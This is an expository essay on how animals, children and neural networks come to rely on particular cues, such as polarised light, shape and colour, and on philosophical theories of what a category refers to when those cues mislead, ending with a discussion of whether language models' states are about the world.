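Males of the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* fly around looking for females, which are large, brown and shiny, with small dents all over their wing cases. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described how males in Western Australia tried to mate with brown beer bottles at the roadside. They laid four bottles on open ground. Two attracted beetles within half an hour, and a total of six males mounted bottles. The males stayed until someone pulled them off.

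Gwynne and Rentz suspected that the cues were the colour of the glass and the way light reflects from the rows of small bumps near the base. Their experiment shows that the bottles attract males, but not which feature attracts them, because every bottle had the colour, the shine and the bumps.

György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics tested such features separately in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?* (1998). Mayflies need water for their eggs, and eggs laid on a road die. Light reflected from water is horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly in the horizontal direction, and many water insects can detect this. Smooth, dark asphalt polarises light in the same way. The researchers laid test sheets near a stream where mayflies swarmed. Shiny black plastic attracted the mayflies, but shiny white plastic, aluminium foil and matt black cloth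 did not. The cloth was as dark as the black plastic and the foil was even shinier, so neither darkness nor shine was enough to attract them. Of these materials, only the black plastic strongly polarised light horizontally.

Biologists use the term evolutionary trap for a cue that used to lead animals to a good choice but leads them to a bad one after the environment changes. Mayflies largely inherit their response, so natural selection shaped most of it, as Beer's search program shaped the circle-catching agent's behaviour. Roads cause a concept shift for mayflies, because strongly polarised light used to indicate water and now often indicates asphalt.

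An imitation can attract an animal more than the original does. Horváth and colleagues reported in 2010 that solar panels polarise light more completely than water does, and that some insects tried to lay eggs on them more often than on water. Dividing the panels with thin white lines made them 10 to 26 times less attractive, without changing the cue the insects use.

### Chicks that have seen only one object

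Newly hatched chicks can walk and feed themselves, so researchers can raise them alone and control every object they see. Chicks also imprint, meaning they become attached to an object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it. Researchers can therefore tell which object a chick takes to be the familiar one from where it stays, without training or rewarding it.

Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, hatched ten chicks in darkness and put each one in a chamber with a screen at either end. For a week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one shown in three still images that alternated once a second. One image showed the object from the front, and the other two showed it turned 15 degrees to either side.

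In the second week, one screen showed this object from other angles, turned up to 60 degrees sideways and up or down. The other screen showed an unfamiliar object of similar size and colour, always from the front, so it usually looked more like what the chick had seen before than the turned object did. A rule that compared the images pixel by pixel would have picked the right object for 20 per cent of the sets of views, and a rule based on a model of early visual processing in the brain would have done so for 28 per cent.

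The chicks spent more time with the right object in 59 per cent of trials, which is only a little better than chance but well above what either rule would achieve. Six of the ten chicks did better than chance individually, or five when the researchers left out the familiar view. All ten stayed close to their object when the other screen was blank, so the chicks that failed had imprinted too. The experiment shows only that three images are enough for some chicks.

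Larger rotations didn't make recognition harder, but chicks did worse when less of the object was visible. Wood and Wood suggest that those views may have hidden the parts the chicks relied on. Chicks in an earlier experiment did better after watching the object rock smoothly through 60 degrees.

*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment, which tested whether chicks would learn the kind of shortcut that made an image classifier miss cows away from grass. Each of 35 chicks grew up with one object rotating in front of one background picture, so the object and the background always appeared together. The chicks still preferred the familiar object when it appeared on a new background, even if the unfamiliar object appeared on the old one. Trained networks often fail when the background changes like this.

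### Chicks reared with line drawings

Adult pigeons and young children can recognise line drawings of objects. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, Wood and Wood (2024) tested whether this ability requires experience with ordinary objects. They compared chicks raised with shaded or solid-coloured objects with chicks raised with only outlines, testing each group on the kind of picture it had grown up with.

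| What the chicks saw in the first week | Above chance, with surfaces | Above chance, outlines only |
|---|---|---|
| One object rocking through 60 degrees | 11 of 11 | 4 of 12 |
| One object turning through 360 degrees | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| A sequence of four flat red shapes | 8 of 12 | 1 of 10 |

In all three experiments, the chicks reared with outlines performed no better than chance as a group. In the first two, the chicks were less attached to the drawings than to the shaded objects, which could have lowered their scores. The third experiment, which used flat red shapes, matters most because the difference in recognition remained even though both groups were equally attached.

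These chicks seem never to have formed a robust category. Their features had not shifted, since the drawings in the test resembled those they had grown up with. One possible reason is that an animal must see surfaces for its brain to develop cells that detect edges. Another is that shading that moves as an object turns helps reveal its three-dimensional shape, though this can't explain the result with flat shapes.

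The word "requires" in the paper's title is too strong. Four chicks in the first experiment recognised their drawing, and the six chicks reared with one of the experiment's two objects did better than chance as a group. The chicks that saw surfaces came from earlier, separately published studies. Wood and Wood add that a chick might see the difference between two drawings but show no preference because it treats them as the same kind of thing. They also note that chicks might develop recognition in a richer world of line drawings.

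### Networks and agents in the chicks' chamber

Most studies compare people and networks that have learned from very different input. The chick experiments avoid this problem because programmers can build a virtual copy of the chamber and give a network much the same views as a chick gets.

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, sent a virtual camera around such a copy and collected 10,000 images from each of four versions of the experiment with the rocking object. Five kinds of network learned from these images without labels. The researchers then froze each network and trained a simple classifier to use its internal states to tell the two test objects apart. The classifier learned from images in 11 ranges of viewpoints and was tested on a twelfth. It was right 68.5 to 82.6 per cent of the time, depending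 on the network.

Part of this success came from the design of the networks, since a 34-layer network with random weights already scored 76.1 per cent. The effect of learning is clearer in smaller networks. One with four layers scored 52.5 per cent before training and 77.2 per cent after learning to give similar internal states to images that appeared close together in time. Most of the networks trained this way also tended to score high and low on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

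Agents that had to act for themselves did much worse. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), Pak, Lee and colleagues put 312 simulated agents in the virtual chamber and rewarded them for finding new or unpredictable views. Only 37 per cent developed a preference for the object they were raised with. In the test with new viewpoints, 87 per cent of chicks recognised their object, compared with 5 per cent of agents. Another 21 per cent of agents reliably chose the wrong object, which was the closer match in pixels.

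The agents in Garimella and colleagues' background experiment learned to approach their object, because their reward grew as the object filled more of their view. But none learned to recognise it independently of the background. The simplest agents' performance fell to chance when both objects were on the old background or both were on new ones.

The two sets of results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The classifier in Pandey and colleagues' main test received the correct labels for both objects from many angles. Its score shows that the network contained the information needed to tell them apart, but an agent with the same information might still act on something else. The chicks had no labels and only one object to learn from.

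Pandey and colleagues also ran a test without labels. They trained a decoder to reconstruct images of the familiar object from the network's internal states, then checked whether it reconstructed that object better than the unfamiliar one. It did for the convolutional network and for three of four transformers. With about 4,800 test images, the difference was highly significant, but for the convolutional network it was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the errors are roughly normal, a random image of the familiar object would be reconstructed better than a random image of the unfamiliar one about 57 per cent of the time.

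Justin Wood, who worked on all these studies, argues in the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge* (2025) that networks with no innate knowledge develop the same recognition skills as chicks by adapting to what they see. This fits the classifier results much better than the agents' behaviour. Another experiment by Wood and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the idea. *Woods' new preprint on object permanence* reports that chicks raised in a virtual world, where they saw thousands of examples of hidden objects not staying where they were, still acted as though objects persist out of sight. Chicks may therefore expect some regularities before they have any evidence for them, and keep expecting them despite evidence against them.

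### Colour after late sight

Researchers can't raise children in controlled chambers, but they can study children who are born with dense cataracts and gain sight only after surgery years later. Project Prakash, which the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha started in India in 2005, treats such children and invites them to join vision studies.

Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, tested ten people from the project, aged 8 to 26 according to The Hindu's *Brains that don’t see in greyscale first over-rely on colours* (2024). The participants named everyday things, such as a tree, a bus or a stack of books, in grey pictures and then in colour ones. Removing the colour markedly reduced their accuracy, even months or years after surgery, while children of the same age with normal sight did about equally well with both.

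The proposed explanation is that children who gain sight late skip an early stage of visual development. A newborn's cone cells are immature, so a baby sees little colour at first and has to learn to recognise things by differences in brightness. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* notes that when children gain sight late, their sensitivity to colour reaches normal levels within days of surgery, although they still see less sharply than other people. Colour is therefore an easy cue for them from the start, and they may come to rely on it too much, which resembles simplicity bias in networks.

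The researchers tested the idea on AlexNet, a standard image-recognition network. A version trained on grey pictures first and colour pictures later recognised both kinds and performed well when the hues changed. A version trained only on colour pictures did well on those but poorly on grey or recoloured ones.

That comparison alone can't show that order matters, because the second network was trained without grey pictures. The researchers also trained a network on colour first and grey later. MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color* reports that this network recognised grey pictures less well than the one that began with grey. Yale Scientific's *Hue's the Thing…*, based partly on an interview with Lukas Vogelsang, reports that it became very good at grey pictures but lost much of its ability with colour ones. In both accounts, the network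 that started with grey did better overall.

A simpler explanation might be that people who gained sight late see less detail, so colour helps them more than it helps others, whatever their early experience. Altinordu, Boynton and Fine (2026), in *Color is Not Important for Object Recognition, Even with Low Vision*, blurred pictures of real scenes and asked 45 people in two experiments whether a named object was present. Colour made little difference at any level of blur. But *Color Vision Under Blur* reports a modest advantage for colour under strong blur in a very similar test. Neither test involved people who had gained sight late, and a short session with blurred pictures is a poor substitute for years of blurred vision.

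### A dispute about percentages

Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, reanalysed the data from the ten patients and the comparison group. They reproduced the original result but reached the opposite conclusion with a different statistical model.

Vogelsang and colleagues subtracted each person's percentage correct for grey pictures from their percentage correct for colour pictures, and used t-tests to compare these differences between groups. This treats a five-point gain as equally large whatever the starting score. However, some people with normal sight got nearly every grey picture right, so they could hardly improve when colour was added.

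Wallis and Martin used log-odds instead. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the log-odds are ln[p / (1 − p)], which rise without limit as p approaches 1. The invented figures below show how much the choice of scale can matter.

| | Grey | Colour | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sight | 95% | 98% | 3 | 0.95 |
| Late sight | 60% | 80% | 20 | 0.98 |

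Adding colour cuts the first group's errors from 5 to 2 in a hundred, and the second group's from 40 to 20. The second group's improvement is almost seven times as large in percentage points, but about the same in log-odds.

In simplified form, the model in the reanalysis is

log-odds = a + b × colour + c × group + d × (colour × group)

with further terms for differences between individuals. The dispute is about d, which measures whether colour helps one group more than the other. Wallis and Martin estimated d at about −0.1, with a range of uncertainty that included zero. They also compared models with and without d, under four different assumptions about how large it was likely to be. The data were between 3 and 33 times as probable under the model without it.

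The higher figure should be treated with caution, because comparisons of this kind tend to favour the simpler model more strongly when the alternative allows for very large effects, and one of the four assumptions did. The uncertainty ranges for d also extended from about −0.6 to as much as 0.5, so a moderate difference between the groups remains possible and would be hard to rule out with ten patients.

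Sinha and Lukas Vogelsang supplied the data and commented on an earlier version of the reanalysis. Henrik Singmann, one of the journal's referees, also checked the result. He found a group difference with models based on percentages but none with a model based on log-odds. In his first-round review of Wallis and Martin's paper, he wrote that it was not obvious which assumption was right. Wallis and Martin still preferred theirs, partly because a model that assumes normally distributed percentages can predict scores above 100%. They added a sentence saying that the conclusion depends on which model one finds more appropriate.

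In an earlier draft, Wallis and Martin also noted that everyone saw the grey pictures before the colour ones, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the objects a second time. The comparison group had the same chance to learn, but its scores were already near 100 per cent and had little room to rise. Wallis and Martin removed this point because it didn't follow from their statistics, though they still consider it an important limitation.

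The reanalysis doesn't change the finding that the patients lost more correct answers than the comparison group when colour was removed. It is unclear whether this happened because they relied more on colour or because they were further from a perfect score. A better test would show pictures in random order and make them hard enough that people with normal sight also made mistakes. The network results still show that early training on colour can make a network brittle, but it is less clear that the same happened to the children.

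### How children come to trust shape

Children learning to talk also have to find out which features to rely on. When an adult points to something and calls it a "dax", the word could apply to other things of the same colour, material, size or shape.

In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (1988), Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds an unfamiliar object, named it, and asked which other objects had the same name. The children tended to accept objects of the same shape, even if the size or texture was quite different, and to reject objects of a different shape. This preference, which psychologists call the shape bias, was weaker when the researchers didn't use a name.

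Smith and colleagues later produced this bias by teaching. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (2002), they brought 17-month-olds into the laboratory over nine weeks to play with unfamiliar objects and hear their names. Objects with the same name shared a shape but differed in other ways. By the end, the children also used shape to decide which objects a new name applied to, and they had learned many more object names at home than children without the training. Children who learned names for groups of objects with varied shapes did not develop the bias.

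These children had learned something more general than what a dax looks like. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this kind of learning with bags of marbles. Someone who has found that several bags each contain marbles of only one colour can draw one purple marble from a new bag and expect the rest to be purple. Similarly, a child who has learned several names that each go with one shape can guess from a single example which objects a new name covers. The child does this by comparing categories, whereas Peters and colleagues find stable features by comparing environments.

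Shape can also mislead, and children don't always rely on it. In a 1991 study, Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke showed two-year-olds a new substance, such as a cream arranged in a particular shape, and gave it a name. The children tended to extend the name to the same substance in other shapes, although they extended names for solid objects by shape. Jones, Smith and Landau reported in the same year that three-year-olds paid more attention to texture if an object had eyes. This makes sense because an animal can change its shape by curling up but usually keeps the same skin or fur.

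A familiar name can also keep children from being misled by appearance. In *Categories and Induction in Young Children* (1986), Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman showed four-year-olds pictures of a tropical fish and a dolphin, and told them that the fish breathed underwater while the dolphin came up for air. The children then saw a shark that looked more like the dolphin, but the researchers called it a fish. Across a set of such problems, the children based their answers on the name rather than the appearance about two thirds of the time. However, an adult had to supply the right name, because the children couldn't have got it from the picture.

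Psychologists disagree about what the shape bias is. Smith and colleagues treat it as a habit of attending to shape that children learn from the names they hear. Gil Diesendruck and Paul Bloom argued in *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?* (2003) that children use shape as evidence of an object's kind. In their experiments, children also chose by shape when asked for something of the same kind, without hearing a new name. The training study is strong evidence that experience with names can create the bias, but it could also fit Diesendruck and Bloom's account, because children might learn from those names that shape is a good guide to kinds.

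## What a category refers to when its cues mislead

A mayfly that lays its eggs on a road is responding to horizontally polarised light, which asphalt reflects as water does. Whether it has mistaken the asphalt for water depends on what its internal state is about. The state is false if it is about water but true if it is about polarised light, though the eggs die in either case. Knowing the cue doesn't settle which it is, because the mayfly would land on the same roads either way. Philosophers have mostly debated this question using the example of a frog.

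### The frog and the pellet

Some frogs flick out their tongues at almost any small, dark thing that moves past at the right speed and distance. This is usually a fly, but experimenters have also got frogs to swallow lead pellets. Suppose that either one puts the frog's visual system into a state, S, which triggers the tongue.

The simplest theory of what S is about is that a state is about whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the best-known objection, the disjunction problem, to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. For the frog, the argument goes like this:

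1. A state is about whatever causes it.
2. Flies cause S, and so do pellets.
3. S is therefore about flies-or-pellets.
4. A pellet is one of the flies-or-pellets, so S is true when a pellet causes it.
5. The same reasoning applies to anything else that causes S, so S can never be false.
6. But a state that represents something must be capable of being false.

Most philosophers respond by rejecting the first premise. They try to separate the causes that determine what a state is about from those that merely trigger it. They must do this without assuming that the state already means something, since meaning is what they want to explain.

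Evolution may not provide such a method, even though frogs have the visual systems they have as a result of catching food with them. Suppose the flies in some pond are the only small, dark, moving things there. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would then bring in the same meals. Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that "selected for" depends on the description used. A mechanism selected for catching flies is not thereby selected for catching "ambient black nuisances", even if all the nuisances are flies. The record of which frogs lived and died is the same under both descriptions, so Fodor doubts that it can favour either.

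In *A Tale of Two Froggies*, Allen compares a frog that lived before pellets were invented with a descendant, the first of its line to meet one. The two have the same visual system, and selection has had no time to act on the response to pellets. If selection history determines what S is about, S must be about the same thing in both frogs. It would be strange for the ancient frog's state to be about lead pellets, so "food or pellet" looks like the wrong description. However, frogs must always have snapped at some things that did them no good. Allen therefore thinks the real issue is whether S can be about anything narrower than everything that triggers it.

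### The object or the pattern on the retina

The fly reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern triggers S. Both the fly and the pattern cause S, so a theory also has to explain why S is about the fly rather than the pattern. Philosophers call this the distality problem.

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examine whether probabilities alone could solve both problems. Under one rule they consider, a state is about whatever is most probable when the state occurs. This rule can never pick "fly" over "fly or pellet", because a fly or pellet is present whenever a fly is.

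Another rule is that a state is about whatever makes the state most probable. Suppose a fly produces the right retinal pattern 90 per cent of the time and a pellet 50 per cent, and the pattern triggers S 95 per cent of the time. If S never occurs without the pattern,

Pr(S | fly) = 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

Pr(S | pellet) = 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475

Pr(S | pattern) = 0.95

The figure for "fly or pellet" lies between 0.475 and 0.855, so "fly" beats it, which solves the disjunction problem. But the retinal pattern beats "fly", and always will as long as flies can trigger S only through the pattern. Roche and Sober tested eight basic rules of this kind and 240 combinations of them. Some solved the disjunction problem and others the distality problem, but none solved both. A successful theory therefore needs something besides these probabilities, such as a history of learning or selection.

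History doesn't automatically help with distality, as an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske shows. Some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets, which line up with the Earth's field and so guide the bacteria down into the sediment, where there is little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. The bacteria have made an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured both, since the magnets indicate oxygen-free water by indicating the field's direction.

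Dretske argued in 1986 that a creature's state can be about a distant feature only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearer signals could stand in for the feature. The bacteria can't learn, so their state would not be definitely about either thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this requirement also seems to rule out any perceptual state an animal is born with, and that Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

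### Is the wide circle an error?

Beer's circle-catching agent is a better test case than the frog because Beer chose what to reward and measured which cue the agent used. The agent mainly used width, and Fitzpatrick's similar agents avoided a circle as wide as the diamond.

A hypothetical, simplified agent is rewarded for catching circles and avoiding diamonds. It has an internal state, D, that makes it move away. (Beer found no such state in his own agent.) During training, D occurs when, and only when, a diamond falls. Then a circle as wide as the diamonds falls, D occurs, and the agent moves away. The agent has failed by the standard of the reward, but it may have misrepresented the circle as a diamond, or it may have correctly represented a wide object and then responded wrongly.

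**Dretske's learning period.** In 1981 Dretske proposed that a state is about whatever it perfectly indicated while the agent was learning. If anything else triggers the state afterwards, the agent is in error. During training, D perfectly indicated both diamonds and wide objects, so when a wide circle triggers D, the agent is wrong if D is about diamonds but right if D is about wide objects.

Fodor objected that if a wide circle had fallen just before the end of training, it would also have triggered D, so we could equally conclude that the agent had learned "diamond or wide circle". Replying that the trainer meant diamonds doesn't help, because this explains the agent's meaning by the trainer's. Fodor also complained that learning has no clear end, though this matters less for a network whose weights an engineer freezes at a known moment. Dretske's defenders could say that the reward would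 have corrected the agent if it had met a wide circle in training. That is true, but then the reward determines what the agent learned, rather than the learning period.

Fodor's own theory, **asymmetric dependence**, explains what a mental state is about by how its causes depend on one another. A fox at dusk can trigger someone's "dog" state because it looks like a dog. If dogs could no longer trigger the state, foxes couldn't either. But if the person learned to recognise foxes, and foxes stopped triggering the state, dogs still would. The fox's power to trigger the state depends on the dog's, and not the reverse, so the state is about dogs and applying it to a fox is an error.

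In the agent, wide circles don't depend on diamonds to trigger D. If diamonds became narrow, they would stop triggering D, but wide circles would still trigger it. Both trigger D because they are wide, so D is about wide things, and the agent is right to be in that state when it sees a wide circle. By the same test, D might even be about a pattern of readings on the agent's rays rather than the object.

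Fodor requires the dependence to hold at a single time, so it isn't enough that width triggers D only because the agent once got rewards for avoiding diamonds. If a past dependence were enough, the salivation of Pavlov's dogs at a bell would wrongly count as a false thought about food, since the bell makes them salivate only because food did so first.

According to Allen, Fodor's theory holds that the frog's response to pellets depends on its response to flies. The circle case makes this dependence look doubtful, since a frog would presumably keep snapping at dark pellets if all the flies turned white.

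**Millikan's teleosemantics.** Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on the function it was selected or trained to serve. On the usual account, a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood kept past hearts in existence. A damaged heart still has this function even if it can't pump. Similarly, a state can have the function of corresponding to something and fail to correspond to it, so these theories allow for error.

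Ruth Millikan starts with the part of the animal that uses the state S. The frog's tongue-flicking system survived because it fed the frog, which it could do only when S corresponded to food. S is therefore about frog food, and a pellet that triggers it causes an error. This also deals with distality, because the frog was nourished by the food and not by the pattern on its retina.

The agent's movement system uses D to move the agent away from the falling object. Moving away earned a reward because the object was a diamond. The diamond's width explains why D occurred, but not why moving away earned a reward. D is therefore about diamonds, and it is an error when the wide circle triggers it. This conclusion depends on how the reward is calculated. Beer's program used each object's actual type, but if it had used a measurement of width, D would be about width.

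Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu makes Millikan's approach look less attractive. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state that occurs when they see something red. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at red flowers or the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state is about the absence of snorf, and nothing in a kimu's brain is about red. Yet if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run towards it. Millikan accepts this consequence of her theory. *How Frogs See the World* objects on empirical grounds that the best scientific explanations of a frog's behaviour refer to small, dark, moving things and not to food.

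**Neander's teleosemantics.** Karen Neander starts with the part of the animal that produces the state. A frog's visual system can't detect whether something is nutritious, so evolution can't have selected it for responding to nutrition. It was sensitive to small, dark, moving things, and on her view the state represents those. A frog that snaps at a pellet therefore represents it correctly, while a brain-damaged frog that snaps at its own leg does not. To explain why the state represents the object rather than the pattern on the retina, Neander adds that the visual system responds to retinal patterns as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round.

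On this theory, D is about wide objects, so applying it to the wide circle isn't an error. The agent can still make other errors. For example, when Beer held an ordinary narrow circle still near the agent, it moved away, which would be an error if its avoidance is supposed to respond to width.

| Theory | What D is about | Is the wide circle an error? |
|---|---|---|
| A state is about whatever causes it | Wide things | No |
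| Dretske's learning period | Diamonds or wide things | Undecided |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Wide things, or ray readings | No |
| Millikan's teleosemantics | Diamonds | Yes |
| Neander's teleosemantics | Wide things | No |

Only Millikan's theory clearly makes the wide circle an error. Neander's seems better for predicting what the agent will do with the next object, because it identifies what the agent detects. Millikan's is better for explaining why the training produced this agent and what counts as success for it. Allen thinks different theories may suit different explanations, and that their use in the sciences will show which are worth having. For example, biologists describe a chicken's alarm call as meaning that a bird of prey is present. They don't include the presence of a listening chicken in the meaning, even though chickens call only when another chicken is listening.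 This will not satisfy philosophers who expect a single answer, but decades of debate about the frog have not produced one. Some philosophers, such as Daniel Dennett, accept that the frog's state has no single precise content.

### When a category follows a hidden nature

Unlike the frog, Harnad's mushroom pickers would admit to a mistake if they brought home a deadly toadstool whose spots had washed off. They would not say that it had been an edible mushroom until the cook got ill.

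Hilary Putnam's 1975 essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"* gives a theory that fits this reaction. Putnam imagines a planet where the rivers are filled with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on Earth could have told the two apart. Putnam nevertheless holds that "water" on Earth already referred only to H₂O, because people used the word for whatever had the same nature as the stuff in their rivers. This is a form of externalism, the view that what a thought or word refers to depends partly on things outside the thinker. The cues help people find water but don't define it, so a category of this kind can keep its reference even when every cue misleads.

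In experiments published in 1989, Frank Keil tested whether children think about animals in this way. Children heard about doctors who operated on a raccoon, dyeing its fur black, bleaching a white stripe down its back and giving it a sac of smelly liquid. The children then saw a picture of a skunk and had to decide what the animal was. Kindergartners mostly answered that it was now a skunk, while fourth-graders mostly answered that it was still a raccoon. Children in every age group accepted that a coffee pot could become a bird feeder if someone rebuilt it as one.

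In other stories, scientists discovered that animals that looked like horses had the insides of cows, and had cows as parents and offspring. Older children tended to call them cows, while younger children tended to call them horses. But even kindergartners weren't fooled when an animal was wearing a costume, so they didn't judge by appearance alone.

These experiments show that people gradually come to treat some categories as having a nature that appearances can hide. They don't show that the categories refer to that nature, because Keil measured what children would call an animal in a story. A child and an adult who disagree about the raccoon might have different categories, or the child might have a false belief about a category they share.

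Putnam's view has other difficulties. A raccoon has the nature of a raccoon, a mammal and an animal, and pointing at one doesn't determine which of these natures the name should follow. A category can also turn out to have two natures. Chemists found that the stones people called jade were two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people went on calling both of them jade. The psychologist Barbara Malt reported in 1994 that people believe tea contains more H₂O than some of the liquids they call water, so what they call a liquid also depends on its source and use.

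More importantly for simple agents, someone who defers to a hidden nature must have some idea that there is one. The circle-catching agent has no such idea, and a circle has no hidden nature to defer to. Robert Rupert's best test theory doesn't require such an idea, but it applies only to natural kinds such as water or dogs. On this theory, a state is about the natural kind that triggers it most reliably. If a state occurs on four out of six meetings with one kind and three out of three with another, it is about the second kind, even though the first has triggered it more often. A mayfly's state may be about water on this theory, because a road isn't a natural kind. But the theory gets this right only because it excludes roads from the start, however reliably they attract mayflies.

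### What is it grounded as, and where?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, treats grounding as a practical matter. Armstrong imagines an encyclopaedia written in Linear A, an ancient script that nobody can read. A short text in both Linear A and English would make the encyclopaedia a source of information about the world again, but it would not do the same for a book of random characters. The two books differ because somebody who knew about the world wrote the encyclopaedia.

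So instead of asking whether an agent's symbols are grounded, Armstrong asks what they are grounded as, and in which contexts. Suppose agent B is trying to interpret a feature f_A that agent A uses. B can't look inside A, so B has only an estimate of that feature, f*_BA. B considers f_A perfectly grounded if B has some feature f_B of its own such that, for every value n and every possible history h_B,

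Q_B(f*_BA = n | h_B, g_B) = Q_B(f_B = n | h_B, g_B)

Here h_B is everything B has received and done, g_B is how B's features connect to that history, and Q_B gives B's probabilities. Whatever B has experienced, B must assign the same probability to A's feature having a given value as to its own feature having that value.

Armstrong considers this condition far too strong. If the feature is the number of people in a room, B should trust A's count when A is in the room and B is outside, but not when they change places. B should also trust it less if the light is poor and the room contains a very lifelike robot. Interpreting another agent's symbols therefore means finding out when the agent is reliable.

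Even then, several interpretations may fit. Suppose A has seen only white rabbits and calls them "gavagai". The word might mean "white rabbit", or it might mean "rabbit" and A believes that all rabbits are white. A's behavior so far fits both interpretations, because a difference in belief can make up for a difference in meaning. A brown rabbit could help separate them if A either refuses to call it "gavagai" or calls it that with surprise.

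This approach gives engineers a usable description of the circle-catching agent. For the training objects, the agent's avoidance is grounded as "diamond". For objects of other widths, it is closer to "wide", but that description also fails slightly below the diamonds' width, where Beer's agent starts catching again. The description does not settle whether avoiding the wide circle is an error.

Armstrong's definition also requires an interpreter, whereas Harnad wanted to explain how symbols could have meaning without one. Armstrong allows that B, the interpreter, might be completely wrong about what goes on inside A and still find A's symbols well grounded. For example, if A feels both fear and disgust when it is cold, and at no other time, B can treat the combination as a single symbol for "cold" and use it to predict the temperature, even if A has no such symbol.

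When GPT-3 was OpenAI's newest GPT language model, Armstrong also argued that a fairly simple model of how people write is enough to predict text, so training would put little pressure on these systems to develop a full model of the world. Armstrong expected their symbols to remain ungrounded and their abilities to level off at or near the best human level. Armstrong proposed testing this by training such a model on physics papers up to 1904 and seeing whether it could come up with relativity.

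The models did not level off there. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026), describes AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, first from Anthropic and then from OpenAI. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and had been an open problem since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions a computer can check. However, recent models learn by reinforcement as well as by predicting text, and Armstrong had listed reinforcement learning among the pressures that could push a model further. The forecast of a plateau was wrong, but the argument about text prediction alone is harder to judge. A proof about polynomials is also little evidence of whether a model's word "rabbit" is connected to rabbits.

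### Are a language model's states about the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state of a language model can be about rabbits if it meets two conditions from teleosemantics. It must carry information about rabbits, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and it must have been selected, through learning or otherwise, for carrying that information.

They think the information condition is easy to meet. People write about the world they live in, so text carries information about it. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. A language model can likewise get information about the world from what people have written and pass it on.

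The selection condition is harder to meet, because a model trained to predict the next word seems to be selected only for getting words right. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue mainly from the further training that chatbots receive. In one common method, people mark the better of two answers, and training makes answers like it more likely. If the judges prefer true answers, the training favours internal states that help the model match the facts. Such states acquire the function of carrying information about the world, and they can have that function even if the model sometimes gets things wrong.

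They argue more tentatively that text prediction may be enough in narrow domains. Othello-GPT is a network that learned only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal states encoded which squares were the player's own, the opponent's or empty. When the researchers changed the encoded state of a square, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

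On this account, having a camera or a body isn't enough to ground a system's states. CLIP came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' tests with shuffled pictures, but Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states are about objects, because it was trained only to match pictures with captions. In their later summary of the argument, the better candidates are robot models trained on the link between what they see, what they do and whether it works. Coelho Mollo and Millière name the π series, which includes the π0 policy that often failed when the camera moved. So how robust a category is apparently doesn't settle whether the states behind it are grounded.

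Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if a minor stage of training determined whether the models have meaning, when the earlier stage already accounts for most of what makes them impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaning are separate matters, since even a simple animal can have meaningful states that a complex machine lacks.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises the more serious objection that models trained only to predict text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that the extra training directs them towards human beliefs, not towards the world. Judges can mark an answer as true only if they believe it. True answers and believed answers mostly coincide in training, as diamonds and wide objects did for the circle-catching agent. But Beer's program rewarded the agent according to what the object really was,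 whereas the judges reward what they believe. If they all share a false belief, the model is rewarded for repeating it. On a theory like Millikan's, this is a reason to think that the model's states are about what people believe.

The objection is strong against training that relies on opinion alone, but weaker if the judges look things up or if the reward comes from something other than human judgement, such as running a program to see whether it works. How much of a model's content is about the world may therefore vary with the subject and the training method. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues instead that the models represent a class of appropriate texts, as defined by the models' makers.

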